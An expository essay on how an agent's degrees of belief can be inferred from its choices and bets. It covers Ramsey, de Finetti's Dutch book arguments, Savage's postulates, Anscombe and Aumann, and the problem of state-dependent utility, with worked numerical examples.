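# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and why self-referential sentences resist it

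## What does it mean to read a belief from behaviour?

An observer can often infer what an agent believes from what it does. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Someone who packs an umbrella probably expects rain, and a dog that waits by the door at six probably expects someone to come home. Philosophers and economists have tried for about a century to turn such inferences into measurements of both the content and the strength of a belief.

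The classic example comes from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. A traveller at a crossroads thinks, but is not sure, that one of the two roads is right. He sets off along it, then sees a man across the fields who could tell him the way. Turning aside to ask is inconvenient, so the surer the traveller is of his road, the shorter the detour he will accept. Ramsey therefore proposed using the longest detour he would accept as a measure of his confidence.

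Let r be the value to the traveller of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the nuisance of walking a distance d to ask. Let p be his degree of belief that he is on the right road. If he presses on without asking, he can expect p × r + (1 − p) × w on average. If he asks, and the man in the field knows the way, he gets r for certain, less the nuisance of the walk. At the longest distance he would just be willing to go, the two come to the same thing, and rearranging gives Ramsey's formula:

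p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

Suppose the traveller values reaching the right town at 100 and the wrong one at 0, and every 20 yards he crosses the field to ask the way subtracts 1. If he would go 400 yards but no further, then at that distance asking and pressing on are worth the same to him. Asking is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and pressing on is worth 100p, where p is his confidence that he is on the right road, so p = 0.8. If he would go up to 800 yards, p = 0.6. The inferred p can't fall below one half, because a traveller less sure than that would have taken the other road.

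The belief we infer depends on how much he values each town as well as on the distance. If the wrong town were worth 50 to him rather than 0, the same 400 yards would give p = 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. An observer who sees how far he walks but misjudges how much he values the towns will therefore misjudge his belief.

Ramsey's degree of belief is now usually called a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The values of the towns are utilities, numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the outcome will occur. The 80 that the traveller could expect from pressing on was an expected utility.

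Most later writers swap the walk across the fields for a bet. A unit bet on a sentence is a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, uses a ticket of this kind to state the central idea. Somewhere between getting the prize for sure and getting nothing lies the value that an agent puts on the ticket, and how far up it lies is her credence:

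credence = (utility of ticket − utility of nothing) / (utility of prize − utility of nothing)

If an agent's credence in rain is 2/3, the value she places on a ticket that wins if it rains is two thirds of the way from the value of losing to the value of winning. Elliott points out that nearly every formal theory of choice keeps something close to this rule, which would be odd if the rule had nothing right about how belief and preference connect. He does not offer it as a definition of credence. There are good counterexamples to it, and real people probably do not follow it exactly, even for simple bets.

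An agent's reported belief is the belief or credence it states when asked. Its revealed credence is the credence that a specified method assigns to it from its choices. If the traveller announces that he is certain of his road and then walks 400 yards to check, his reported belief is 1 and his revealed credence, by Ramsey's method, is 0.8. This difference doesn't settle which number is right, because he may have been boasting or he may enjoy walking.

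A credence also differs from what people ordinarily call a belief. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. She knows that her chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she is careful not to conclude that she will lose. She then wins. Williamson argues that she was not mistaken about anything, so she never believed that her ticket would lose, despite her high credence. On his account, believing something outright means being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do, and Lottie relied only on the premise about her chance of losing. Her bets are therefore a good guide to her credence but not to what she believes outright.

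### Why not just ask?

Asking people what they believe is easy and usually works. Lewis (1974) holds in *Radical Interpretation* that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have some special reason for deception or secrecy. Such reasons are common. A witness, a poker player and a company reporting its own prospects all have reasons to say something other than what they believe.

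Other agents cannot answer questions, so if they have beliefs, we cannot discover them by asking. Williamson points out that animals without language and very small children still combine information from various sources and act on it, including when the information is wrong.

An agent can also be honest but mistaken about itself. A driver may sincerely say that she trusts her new brakes, yet still start to slow down a hundred yards early. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one way to explain this, which Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* sets out in detail. Dennett distinguishes opinion, which is assent to a sentence, from belief, which can come in degrees and explains what people do, including which bets they take and which sentences they assent to. On this view, asking the driver whether she trusts her brakes reveals her opinion, but her early braking is better evidence of her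 belief.

### Two views of what the choices reveal

Not everyone agrees on what the observer is looking for. On the definitional view, a belief is simply the probability that best describes the agent's choices. Elliott quotes a careful version from the philosopher Patrick Maher, who holds that attributing probabilities and utilities to someone is a way of interpreting her preferences. The attribution is correct if it is part of an interpretation that makes good enough sense of those preferences, and better sense than any rival. On this view, there is no further fact that the attribution has to match.

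On the evidential view, a belief is a state of the agent that exists independently of the agent's choices and helps to cause them. The choices are evidence of the belief, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence of the temperature. Elliott argues that Ramsey did not hold the definitional view, although people often attribute it to him because he wrote that his method amounts roughly to defining a degree of belief by the odds at which someone would bet. Ramsey also called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", and the cause of a preference cannot be that same preference.

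Economists divide in a similar way. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), those who design tools for eliciting beliefs assume that there is an actual belief to find, while those who prove theorems about choice treat belief as a parameter in a model and care little whether anyone holds it.

For many purposes, the difference between the evidential and definitional views doesn't matter. A bookmaker who wants to predict an agent's next bet can use the same number on either view. The difference matters when two credences fit the agent's choices equally well. A defender of the evidential view can say that one of them is right, even though the choices don't show which. On Maher's version of the definitional view, if neither interpretation makes better sense of the agent, there may be nothing left to find out. More observation could help only if the agent has a definite belief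 that its choices haven't yet revealed.

Williamson challenges the definitional view with the example of someone who refuses all bets on religious grounds. This man may still have credences, such as a high credence that people who bet go to hell. Suppose an observer offers him a free ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow. If he values hell at minus 1,000,000, a credence of just two in a million that God sends gamblers there gives him an expected loss of 2. That is more than the ticket could pay, so he refuses it whether his credence in rain is 0.1 or 0.9.

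If credences are nothing but betting rates, this man has no credence about rain, which is hard to accept when he is hurrying to get his hay in. A defender of the definitional view can reply that hurrying is a choice too. The probabilities that best describe all his choices will include a fairly high one for rain, and his refusal to bet fits a credence about hell. On the evidential view, he had a credence about rain all along, and a bet was the wrong way to measure it. His refusal therefore refutes the idea that credences are betting rates, but not the wider definitional view.

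An agent's bets can be a poor guide to her beliefs even when she has no scruples about betting. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that an agent's credence in a sentence can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. A woman who is almost sure that she won't gamble today should still pay nothing for a unit bet that she won't, because placing the bet would make her lose it.

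The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a case that is harder for the wider definitional view to handle, and Elliott's paper is a reply to it. They imagine a Zen monk who gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, but who is indifferent among all things, so every possible set of credences fits his choices equally well. Elliott sharpens the problem with two such monks, Zee and Zed, who have lived the same kind of life on the same evidence but whose credences differ slightly. If that is possible, no record of their actual preferences could tell them apart.

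Elliott distinguishes the two monks, whose actual choices never differ, by asking what each would prefer if his beliefs stayed fixed and his desires changed. Suppose Zee's credence in rain is 0.7 and Zed's is 0.4. If both wanted a prize worth 1, and were offered a choice between a ticket that wins the prize if it rains and another good worth exactly 0.7 for certain, Zee would be indifferent and Zed would take the sure thing.

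This keeps belief closely tied to preference, but it is little help to an observer who has only the monks' behaviour to go on. Elliott illustrates the idea with a see-through robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Engineers can hold the robot's beliefs fixed while they work through the possible settings of its desires, but nobody can do this to a monk. Elliott also says explicitly that he is asking what credences are and how numbers can represent them, not how to discover them by watching choices.

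### Quine, Dennett and Lewis

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went beyond the definitional view. He imagined a translator among people whose language is wholly unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and a native says "gavagai". She can translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and since the two are always present together, the native's yes and no will fit both translations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine meant there is no fact about which translation is right, not that the right one is hard to discover. The same doubt extends to asking people what they believe, since their answers are also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Jago quotes Quine's opinion that talk of beliefs is "practically indispensable" but has no place in a strict account of what exists, which contains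 only organisms, their physical make-up and what they do.

Dennett tried to avoid choosing a side. His intentional stance is a strategy for prediction. The observer decides to treat a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts this strategy can discern it, and that only the strategy's success confirms it. That puts him nearer to the definitional view. The strategy is weakest in its reliance on what an agent ought to believe. Jago points out that a student who knows the rules of logic ought to believe everything that follows from them, and so ought to get full marks in the exam, but few students do. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and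 revising downwards as needed. Jago looks for a rule for how far to revise, and finds none that works.

Lewis's radical interpretation begins with a man called Karl and every physical fact about him: how he moves, what he is made of, his history, and what causes what inside him. The task is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words from these facts. Lewis meant this as a way to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?", not as a practical procedure. One constraint he proposed, the principle of rationalization, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his action has the highest expected utility of those available to him. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed if we had had his lifetime of evidence. For Lewis, to be a system of beliefs is to fit such principles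 more or less well.

Lewis let the interpreter use more than choices, so two people who choose alike might still differ in what they believe. His view therefore differs from the definitional view, though it sounds similar, and he later moved further away from it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his first statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". In the revised theory, as Elliott explains it, an inner state counts as a particular belief because of the role it plays in typical members of Karl's kind. An unusual Karl could then have beliefs that fit his own choices badly. His choices would still be evidence of what he believes, but they may mislead an observer who sees nothing else.

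Whether the traveller's road was the right one did not depend on what he thought about it. But when a sentence is about the agent's own belief or bet, the agent can change whether it is true by coming to believe it or buying a ticket on it.

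## How is a degree of belief calculated from bets and choices?

Rain is a good test case because nothing an agent believes or buys today will change whether it rains tomorrow. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.75 that it will. An observer doesn't know this number, but can offer her choices and see what she takes. The four classic ways to infer the number from her choices all assume that she picks the option with the highest expected utility. They differ in how they separate her belief about the weather from her desire for the prize.

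### Ramsey: measure the desires first

An observer could work out how confident Ramsey's traveller was only by knowing how much he valued each town. In the same essay, Ramsey set out a fuller method that begins by measuring such values. The outcomes can be sums of money, and the observer need not assume that £100 is worth twice as much to Nora as £50.

The first step is to find a proposition that Nora doesn't care about and thinks as likely as not. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if the agent doesn't mind whether it is true, whatever else is the case. (The term has nothing to do with morality.) A coin toss will usually do. The observer offers her either £100 on heads and nothing on tails, or the same bet with the sides swapped. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be one half. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the algebra.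 If h is her credence in heads and u stands for utility, indifference means that

h × u(£100) + (1 − h) × u(£0) = h × u(£0) + (1 − h) × u(£100)

Nora would rather have £100 than nothing, so the two sides can be equal only if h = 1/2.

The observer can now use the coin to measure how much Nora values different sums of money. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give winning nothing a utility of 0 and winning £100 a utility of 1. The observer then looks for the sum that Nora finds exactly as good as a bet that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. Suppose it is £40. The bet has an expected utility of 0.5, so £40 does too. If a toss between £40 and £100 is worth £65 to her, then £65 has a utility of 0.75. If a toss between nothing and £40 is worth £18, then £18 has a utility of 0.25.

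Only then does the observer ask about the weather. Nora can have £100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, or a fixed sum either way. Suppose she is indifferent when the fixed sum is £65. Her credence then follows from Elliott's rule for tickets, which Ramsey had stated more generally:

credence in rain = (a − c) / (b − c)

where a is the utility of the sure outcome, b the utility of what she gets if it rains, and c the utility of what she gets if it doesn't. Here that is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. An observer who had put in pounds instead of utilities would have got 0.65.

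The choice of utility scale doesn't affect the answer. If getting nothing had utility 10 and getting £100 had utility 12, then getting £65 would have utility 11.5, and 1.5 / 2 is still 0.75. The answer could change, though, if Nora enjoys money less on a wet day. Ramsey allowed for this in a footnote by making the weather part of the outcome, so that b is the utility of having £100 and rain.

This takes 22 choices if the observer halves the range each time. Finding a sum between £0 and £100 to the nearest pound takes about seven choices. The £40 sum takes seven, the £65 sum takes six because the range is smaller, and the price of the rain bet takes seven. The last two choices check the coin, by adding a penny first to one side of the bet and then to the other. If Nora had valued the rain bet at £60, which is not yet on the scale, the observer would have had to keep dividing the scale until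 £60 was on it.

Ramsey also sketched a representation theorem, a proof that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* counts eight axioms. Some are easy to accept, such as the one ruling out circular preferences. Another requires that for any two outcomes there is a third exactly halfway between them in utility, which is possible only if there are infinitely many outcomes. The method also needs at least one ethically neutral proposition. A coin landing heads, for example, isn't neutral for a gambler who loves heads for its own sake. Ramsey gave no reason to think that an ethically neutral proposition exists.

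Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew this was an idealisation and described the theory as "now universally discarded", but he thought it close enough to the truth to be useful. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, he stopped reading subjective probability as psychology and instead treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

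### De Finetti: read the price

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed his theory independently of Ramsey, used a much shorter method. An observer offers Nora a unit bet that pays £1 if it rains. Her expected payoff is 0.75 × £1 + 0.25 × £0, or 75p. If she values small sums of money evenly, 75p is both the most she will pay for the bet (her buying price) and the least she will accept to sell the same bet to someone else (her selling price). Dividing that price by the £1 stake gives the observer her degree of belief, 0.75. Finding the price to the nearest penny takes about seven yes-or-no choices.

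One choice is enough if Nora names the price herself and someone else then decides whether she buys or sells at that price. If she thinks a ticket is worth 75p but says 80p, she may have to buy one for more than she thinks it is worth. If she says 70p, she may have to sell one for less. She expects to lose nothing either way only if she says 75p, so it is in her interest to be honest.

All this depends on how she values money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that the utility of a person's wealth grows with its logarithm, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* applies this to someone who owns only £1, has a credence of 1/2 in rain, and can buy a unit bet on rain for 40p. Winning would leave her with £1.60 and losing with 60p. The expected change in utility is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.51 = −0.02, so she refuses, and an observer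 who reads prices as credences would put hers below 0.4. By the same formula, she would pay at most 38p for the bet and sell one for no less than 62p. If she owned £1,000, both prices would be within a fraction of a penny of 50p.

Small stakes therefore usually remove most of the distortion, but someone who is 20p short of the bus fare home may take a poor bet for the chance of winning 20p.

### What the prices have to add up to

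Suppose Nora prices a ticket on rain at 75p and a ticket on no rain at 35p. An opponent sells her both for £1.10. Exactly one pays £1, so she loses 10p whatever the weather. If she had priced the second ticket at 15p, the opponent would have bought both from her for 90p and collected £1.

The proof is similar for any such pair of prices, x and y. If x + y is more than 1, she buys both tickets and loses x + y − 1. If it is less than 1, she issues both and loses 1 − (x + y). She avoids a sure loss only if x + y is exactly 1.

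A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee her a loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, proves the general theorem that there is a Dutch book against any set of prices that breaks the rules of probability. The rules are that no price is negative, that a ticket certain to win costs exactly £1, and that the price of a ticket on "A or B" is the sum of the separate prices when A and B can't both be true. An agent with a negative price for a ticket would pay someone to take it, and might then have to pay out on it too. An agent who prices a certain winner at 90p will issue it for 90p and owe £1.

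Breaking the addition rule costs Nora money, as we can see by dividing tomorrow's rain by when it starts. She prices "the first rain falls in the morning" at 50p, "the first rain falls after noon" at 35p and "it rains tomorrow" at 75p. She buys the first two tickets for 85p and issues the third for 75p.

| Weather | Difference in prices | Her tickets pay | She pays out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
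| First rain in the morning | −10p | +100p | −100p | −10p |
| First rain after noon | −10p | +100p | −100p | −10p |
| Dry all day | −10p | 0 | 0 | −10p |

De Finetti published a full proof in 1931. The theorem alone gives nobody a reason to follow the rules, because it doesn't rule out that people who follow them are just as exposed to a guaranteed loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that there is no Dutch book against prices that obey the rules. The idea is that an agent who prices tickets by a probability function accepts only bets whose expected payoff is zero or more. The expected payoff of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate expected payoffs, so it can't be negative either, as it would be if the collection guaranteed a loss.

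De Finetti extended the method to conditional credences, such as how confident Nora is of thunder if it rains. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes de Finetti's analogy with a bet that has three possible results. Nora's ticket pays £1 if it rains with thunder, pays nothing if it rains without thunder, and refunds her money if the day stays dry. If she prices a £1 ticket on "rain and thunder" at 15p and one on rain at 75p, the conditional ticket should cost 15/75 of a pound, or 20p. If she pays 30p for it instead, an opponent can have her sell a ticket on "rain and thunder" for 15p and buy three tenths of a ticket on rain for 22.5p, and she then loses 7.5p whatever the weather.

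Conditional bets can mislead an observer in their own way. Hájek adapts an example about being spied on by the CIA. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know, because it is good at hiding. But you should pay a lot for a bet that you will know, if the bet stands only once the spying has come out, since you will know by the time anyone settles it.

A Dutch book shows an observer that the prices can't all be the credences of an agent whose beliefs obey the rules of probability. The fault may lie in the agent's beliefs or in how the observer inferred them from the prices. Nora valued £100 on rain at £65, and by the same scale she would value £100 on no rain at £18. These values add up to only £83, although her credences add up to 1 and she has made no mistake. She wouldn't sell the two bets together for £83, because the pair is certain to pay £100. Hájek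 argues that every Dutch book made of several bets depends on the package principle, the assumption that a collection of bets is worth the sum of its parts.

Hájek objects to having the bets pay out in utility instead of money, because utilities are usually defined through a representation theorem like Ramsey's. That theorem already supplies credences that obey the rules of probability, so the Dutch book argument would be redundant.

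### Savage: compare first, then count

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage avoided the problem of money in another way, by starting with comparisons. For example, Nora might be choosing between a ticket that pays £100 if it rains and one that pays £100 if a coin lands heads. The prize is the same, so if she prefers the ticket on rain, she must think rain is more likely than heads.

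A single comparison shows only how Nora ranks two events by likelihood. To put a number on her credence in rain, we can compare rain with the results of coin tosses. Two tosses of the coin have four possible sequences. If Nora doesn't mind which of the four her £100 depends on, she considers them equally likely, so her credence in each is 1/4. Suppose she is then offered a choice between £100 if it rains and £100 if at least one toss lands heads, which happens in three of the four sequences. If she is indifferent, her credence in rain is 3/4.

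Most credences fall between two marks on the ruler. If Nora's were 0.7, three tosses would place it between 5/8 and 6/8, and ten tosses would place it between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024. Each new toss halves the gap and takes one more choice, so seven choices are enough to place any credence within 1/128. Nora's indifference between the sequences shows that she treats them as equally likely, so the observer doesn't have to assume that the coin is fair or that she thinks it is.

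Savage then asked what an agent's preferences must be like for her degrees of belief to be calculated from her choices in general. His theory covers preferences between acts. An act, such as a bet on rain, fixes a result for every possible state of the world. He laid down six main postulates, and a seventh that matters only when there are infinitely many possible results.

The first is that Nora can rank any two acts and that her rankings never form a cycle. The second, usually called the sure-thing principle, is why likelihoods can be added. Suppose she would rather have a ticket that wins if the first rain falls in the morning than one that wins if it falls after noon. If the observer changes both tickets so that they also win on a dry day, she should still prefer the first, because the change is the same for both.

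The next two postulates separate belief from desire. If she prefers £100 to £40, she must prefer it whatever the weather. And if she would rather win £100 on rain than on heads, she must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a bicycle. Otherwise, an observer couldn't tell from her choices which of the two she thinks likelier. The fifth postulate requires only that she prefer something to something else, since an observer couldn't infer the beliefs of an agent who is indifferent between all options, like Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk.

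The sixth ensures that the world can be divided finely enough to measure Nora's degrees of belief. Whenever she prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the world into finitely many parts, each so unlikely that changing the result in any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference. For example, suppose she prefers the ticket on rain to the ticket on heads. Adding a holiday to the ticket on heads should not change her mind if she gets the holiday only when a hundred further tosses all land heads.

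Savage proved that if Nora's preferences satisfy the postulates, exactly one probability function describes them, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. She prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Savage derives her credences before her utilities, whereas Ramsey had to measure utilities first. The probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same to Nora in every state of the world, and a different assumption about how its value varies between states can give different probabilities.

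De Finetti hoped to start from only judgements of the form "A is more likely than B". He conjectured that five simple conditions on these judgements would be enough to fix a probability function. *Probabilism* explains that a sixth condition is needed, and it is so complicated that many people struggle to accept it as a rule of rationality. The chapter also points out that if credences are defined through such a theorem, an agent who breaks the conditions has no numerical credences at all, not even hidden or distorted ones, because the definition doesn't apply to her.

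Savage's theorem covers far more choices than the seven needed to estimate the probability of rain to within 1/128. Ten coin tosses combined with rain or no rain give 2,048 states of the world. Even if an act can only pay £100 or nothing in each state, the number of different acts has 617 digits. Savage's sixth postulate requires infinitely many states.

### Anscombe and Aumann: calibrate against a known chance

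Savage had to use Nora's own preferences to construct a scale for measuring her beliefs. In *A Definition of Subjective Probability*, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) assumed that she already knows the chances of some events and used those chances as the scale. They called a bet with known chances a roulette lottery, and a bet on something with no agreed chance, like the result of a race, a horse lottery.

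To measure Nora's credence in rain, put 100 balls in an urn, some of them red. She can have £100 if it rains or £100 if she draws a red ball. The observer changes the number of red balls until she is indifferent, which happens at 75. Then, if p is her credence in rain,

p × u(£100) + (1 − p) × u(£0) = 0.75 × u(£100) + 0.25 × u(£0)

and since u(£100) is greater than u(£0), p must be 0.75. The observer never has to find out what either utility is, so it doesn't matter how Nora values money, as long as she values it the same on a wet day as on a dry one. The search takes about seven choices.

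Known chances also make the theorem much easier to prove. The observer can combine any two acts by letting a roulette wheel decide which of them Nora gets. The main axiom, known as independence, says that if she prefers one act to another, she must still prefer it when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third act. Anscombe and Aumann add axioms much like Savage's first, third and fifth, and one that rules out treating any result as infinitely better than another. Like Savage, they get a single probability function and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, but their proof works with only a handful of states. However, they must assume that Nora's credence in drawing a red ball matches the proportion of red balls. If she suspects that the observer has rigged the urn, her credence may not be 0.75 even when 75 of the 100 balls are red.

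People use the same idea in everyday life to put a number on their own confidence. Julia Galef describes it in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) as the equivalent bet test, which she adapted from Douglas Hubbard. Nora imagines winning £10,000 if it rains, or winning it if a die shows four or less. She prefers to bet on rain, so her credence in rain is above 4/6, or about 0.67. When a five also wins, she prefers the die, so her credence is below 5/6, or about 0.83. A wheel with more divisions would narrow the range further.

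The test gives her no new evidence about the weather, but it helps her turn a vague feeling into a number. Since she only imagines the bets, the number depends on what she believes she would choose. If she tells someone the result, it is a reported belief, and it may not match what she would do with £10,000 at stake.

### Choices that nobody makes

Nora will face very few of these choices in her life, and nobody could face all the choices that the theorems cover. The methods therefore measure her dispositions, meaning what she would choose if someone made the offer. *Probabilism* compares credence with mass. A piece of iron has a mass of 2 kg if it would balance two copies of the standard kilogram, even if nobody ever weighs it.

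The comparison with a thermometer works less well for agents. A thermometer usually cools the soup too little to matter, but an offer can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. To test someone on every outcome she might care about, Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could persuade her of that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection that anyone who came to believe she was dealing with such an experimenter would have changed her mind about a great deal, and her other beliefs might change as a result.

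An ordinary bet on rain disturbs Nora's beliefs much less, though a long series of bets could still make her richer, bored or suspicious. An experimenter can keep her wealth steady by recording all her choices and playing out only one, picked at random.

Another difficulty arises if Nora has no settled disposition to choose. She might value the ticket on rain at 75p when the observer mentions the forecast first, and at 60p when he first mentions that yesterday was dry, although she knew both facts all along. Ramsey thought it would be absurd for an agent's choices to depend on exactly how someone presents the options to her. Nora's choices would depend on this, so making her more offers would only produce more prices, and nothing in her dispositions would make any one of them her credence.

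## What must be assumed for choices to fix one set of beliefs?

Savage's theorem gives an observer a single probability function for an agent whose choices satisfy his postulates, but only if a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. This condition often fails. Money for a taxi home is worth more on a wet night than on a dry one, and a farmer needs money more after a bad harvest than after a good one. Economists call this variation in a prize's value state-dependent utility.

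The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which describes a man who loves his wife. She is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer offers him bets on the operation to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. But money will mean less to him if she dies, so he may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks her death just as likely.

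Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr Smith and works through several ways in which he might react to his wife's death. In one of them, he would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much. Suppose that he thinks survival and death equally likely, and that each pound has a utility of 2 to him if she lives and 1 if she dies. A bet that pays him £x if she lives and £y if she dies then has an expected utility of

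1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + y/2

Now imagine a Mr Jones, who has never met Mrs Smith. He thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die, and a pound has a utility of 1 to him either way. For him, the same bet has an expected utility of

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (x + y/2)

Mr Jones's figure is always two thirds of Mr Smith's, so the two men rank every possible bet in the same order.

| Bet | Expected utility for Mr Smith | Expected utility for Mr Jones |
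|---|---|---|
| £70 for certain | 105 | 70 |
| £100 if she lives | 100 | 66.7 |
| £60 for certain | 90 | 60 |
| £100 if she dies | 50 | 33.3 |

None of the four classic methods can distinguish the two men. Both would pay up to 67p for a bet that pays £1 if she lives. Both would be indifferent between winning a prize if she lives and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball when two thirds of the balls are red. The methods therefore give a credence of 2/3 for both men, which is wrong for Mr Smith.

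### Why the choices stay the same

The trick works for any agent and any number of states. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let u(x, s) be the utility of getting x in that state. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply each credence by its factor, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

p′(s) = k(s) × p(s) / N, where N is the sum of k(s) × p(s) over all the states

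Then divide the utilities in each state by the same factor:

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s)

In the new description, each state's contribution to an option's expected utility is

p′(s) × u′(x, s) = [k(s) × p(s) / N] × [u(x, s) / k(s)] = p(s) × u(x, s) / N

The factor k(s) cancels, and every option's expected utility is divided by the same number N, so the agent's choices stay the same.

Mr Smith becomes Mr Jones with a factor of 2 for the state in which she lives and 1 for the state in which she dies. N is then 1.5, the credences become 1/1.5 = 2/3 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and a pound is worth 1 in both states. Factors of 1 and 9 would instead give a credence of 0.1 that she lives, with money worth 18 times as much to him if she lives as if she dies. An observer can get any credence strictly between 0 and 1 from the same choices by using suitable factors.

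Savage's postulates guarantee that some description of the agent's choices exists in which prizes are worth the same in every state, but not that this description is the true one. Baccelli calls the extra assumption that it is true "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", because no choice between bets could be evidence for or against it.

In some cases, the observer can at least see that something is wrong. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that £x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He still thinks the two equally likely. He can choose between a prize if she dies (probability 0.5) and the same prize if she lives and a spinner with five equal sections lands on red (probability 0.1). If the prize is £100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. If the prize is £9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 =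 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the first. Only the prize has changed, but his choices seem to rank the two events differently. This breaks Savage's fourth postulate, even though his beliefs are coherent.

Mr Smith might also become an ascetic who would rather not have the money. He would then prefer a ticket that can never win to a ticket that wins if she dies. An observer who took this preference as a judgement of likelihood would have to conclude that Mr Smith thinks her death less likely than something impossible. This breaks the third postulate, so the observer again gets a warning.

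He gets no warning if Mr Smith would be so devastated that no sum of money could matter to him. Mr Smith would then pay nothing for a ticket on her death, whatever he thought its chances were, and his choices would satisfy all of Savage's postulates. The method would assign him a credence of 0 in her death, although his real credence is 1/2. Baccelli describes a similar case, in which a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won on it. Her bets would badly mislead anyone who used them to forecast the election.

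### Savage's reply

Savage agreed that the problem was serious, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas). His theory treats states of the world and results for the agent as separate, so any result can be paired with any state. If having a healthy wife is part of the result, Mr Smith must be able to consider an act that gives him a healthy wife even in the state in which she dies in surgery. Savage said he could contemplate such an act.

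If Mr Smith could do so too, the assumption would be reasonable, since £100 and a healthy wife might well be worth the same to him in every state. But no observer can offer him that bet. His preferences about it would be between imaginary outcomes, and the observer could learn them only by asking him.

Other theorists have answered that the problem doesn't matter. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports an early view that treating utility as the same in every state is just a convenient way to separate tastes from probabilities. The resulting probabilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs, but they predict her bets equally well. That is enough if we only want to predict her bets. But an investor who consults an expert on house prices wants to know what the expert believes, not whether the expert will buy a house, so that she can decide what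 to buy herself.

The same applies to psychologists who study whether people believe what they would like to be true. If supporters of each party bet on their own candidate, they may be overconfident, or they may enjoy their winnings more when their side wins.

On the definitional view, the observer could stipulate that prizes have the same utility in every state, and Mr Smith's credence would then be 2/3. But if his wife asked him, as a surgeon, whether to have the operation, he would honestly answer that her chances are even, and it would be odd to tell him that his bets prove him wrong about his own opinion. On the evidential view, his credence was 1/2 all along, and the bets failed to show it.

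One way to recover it is to ask what he would choose if he were certain of the odds. Suppose he says that if her chance of survival were known to be 1/2, he would be indifferent between £100 if she lives and £200 if she dies. Money is then worth twice as much to him if she lives. If the observer finds from his real choices that he is indifferent between £100 if she lives and £800 if she dies, his credence c in her survival must satisfy c × 200 = (1 − c) × 800, which gives c = 0.8. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proved a theorem that uses hypothetical preferences of this kind. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. But Mr Smith has nothing at stake when he answers hypothetical questions, and his answers depend on how well he can predict himself.

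### Finding the belief through a proxy

Tsakas instead uses real bets on something other than the outcome the agent cares about. In his version of the story, a man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that would cost $10,000 and pay $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would imply a credence of 0.9 in his recovery, because a 0.9 chance of losing $10,000 would balance a 0.1 chance of gaining $90,000. But she would enjoy money much more if he were well enough to share it.

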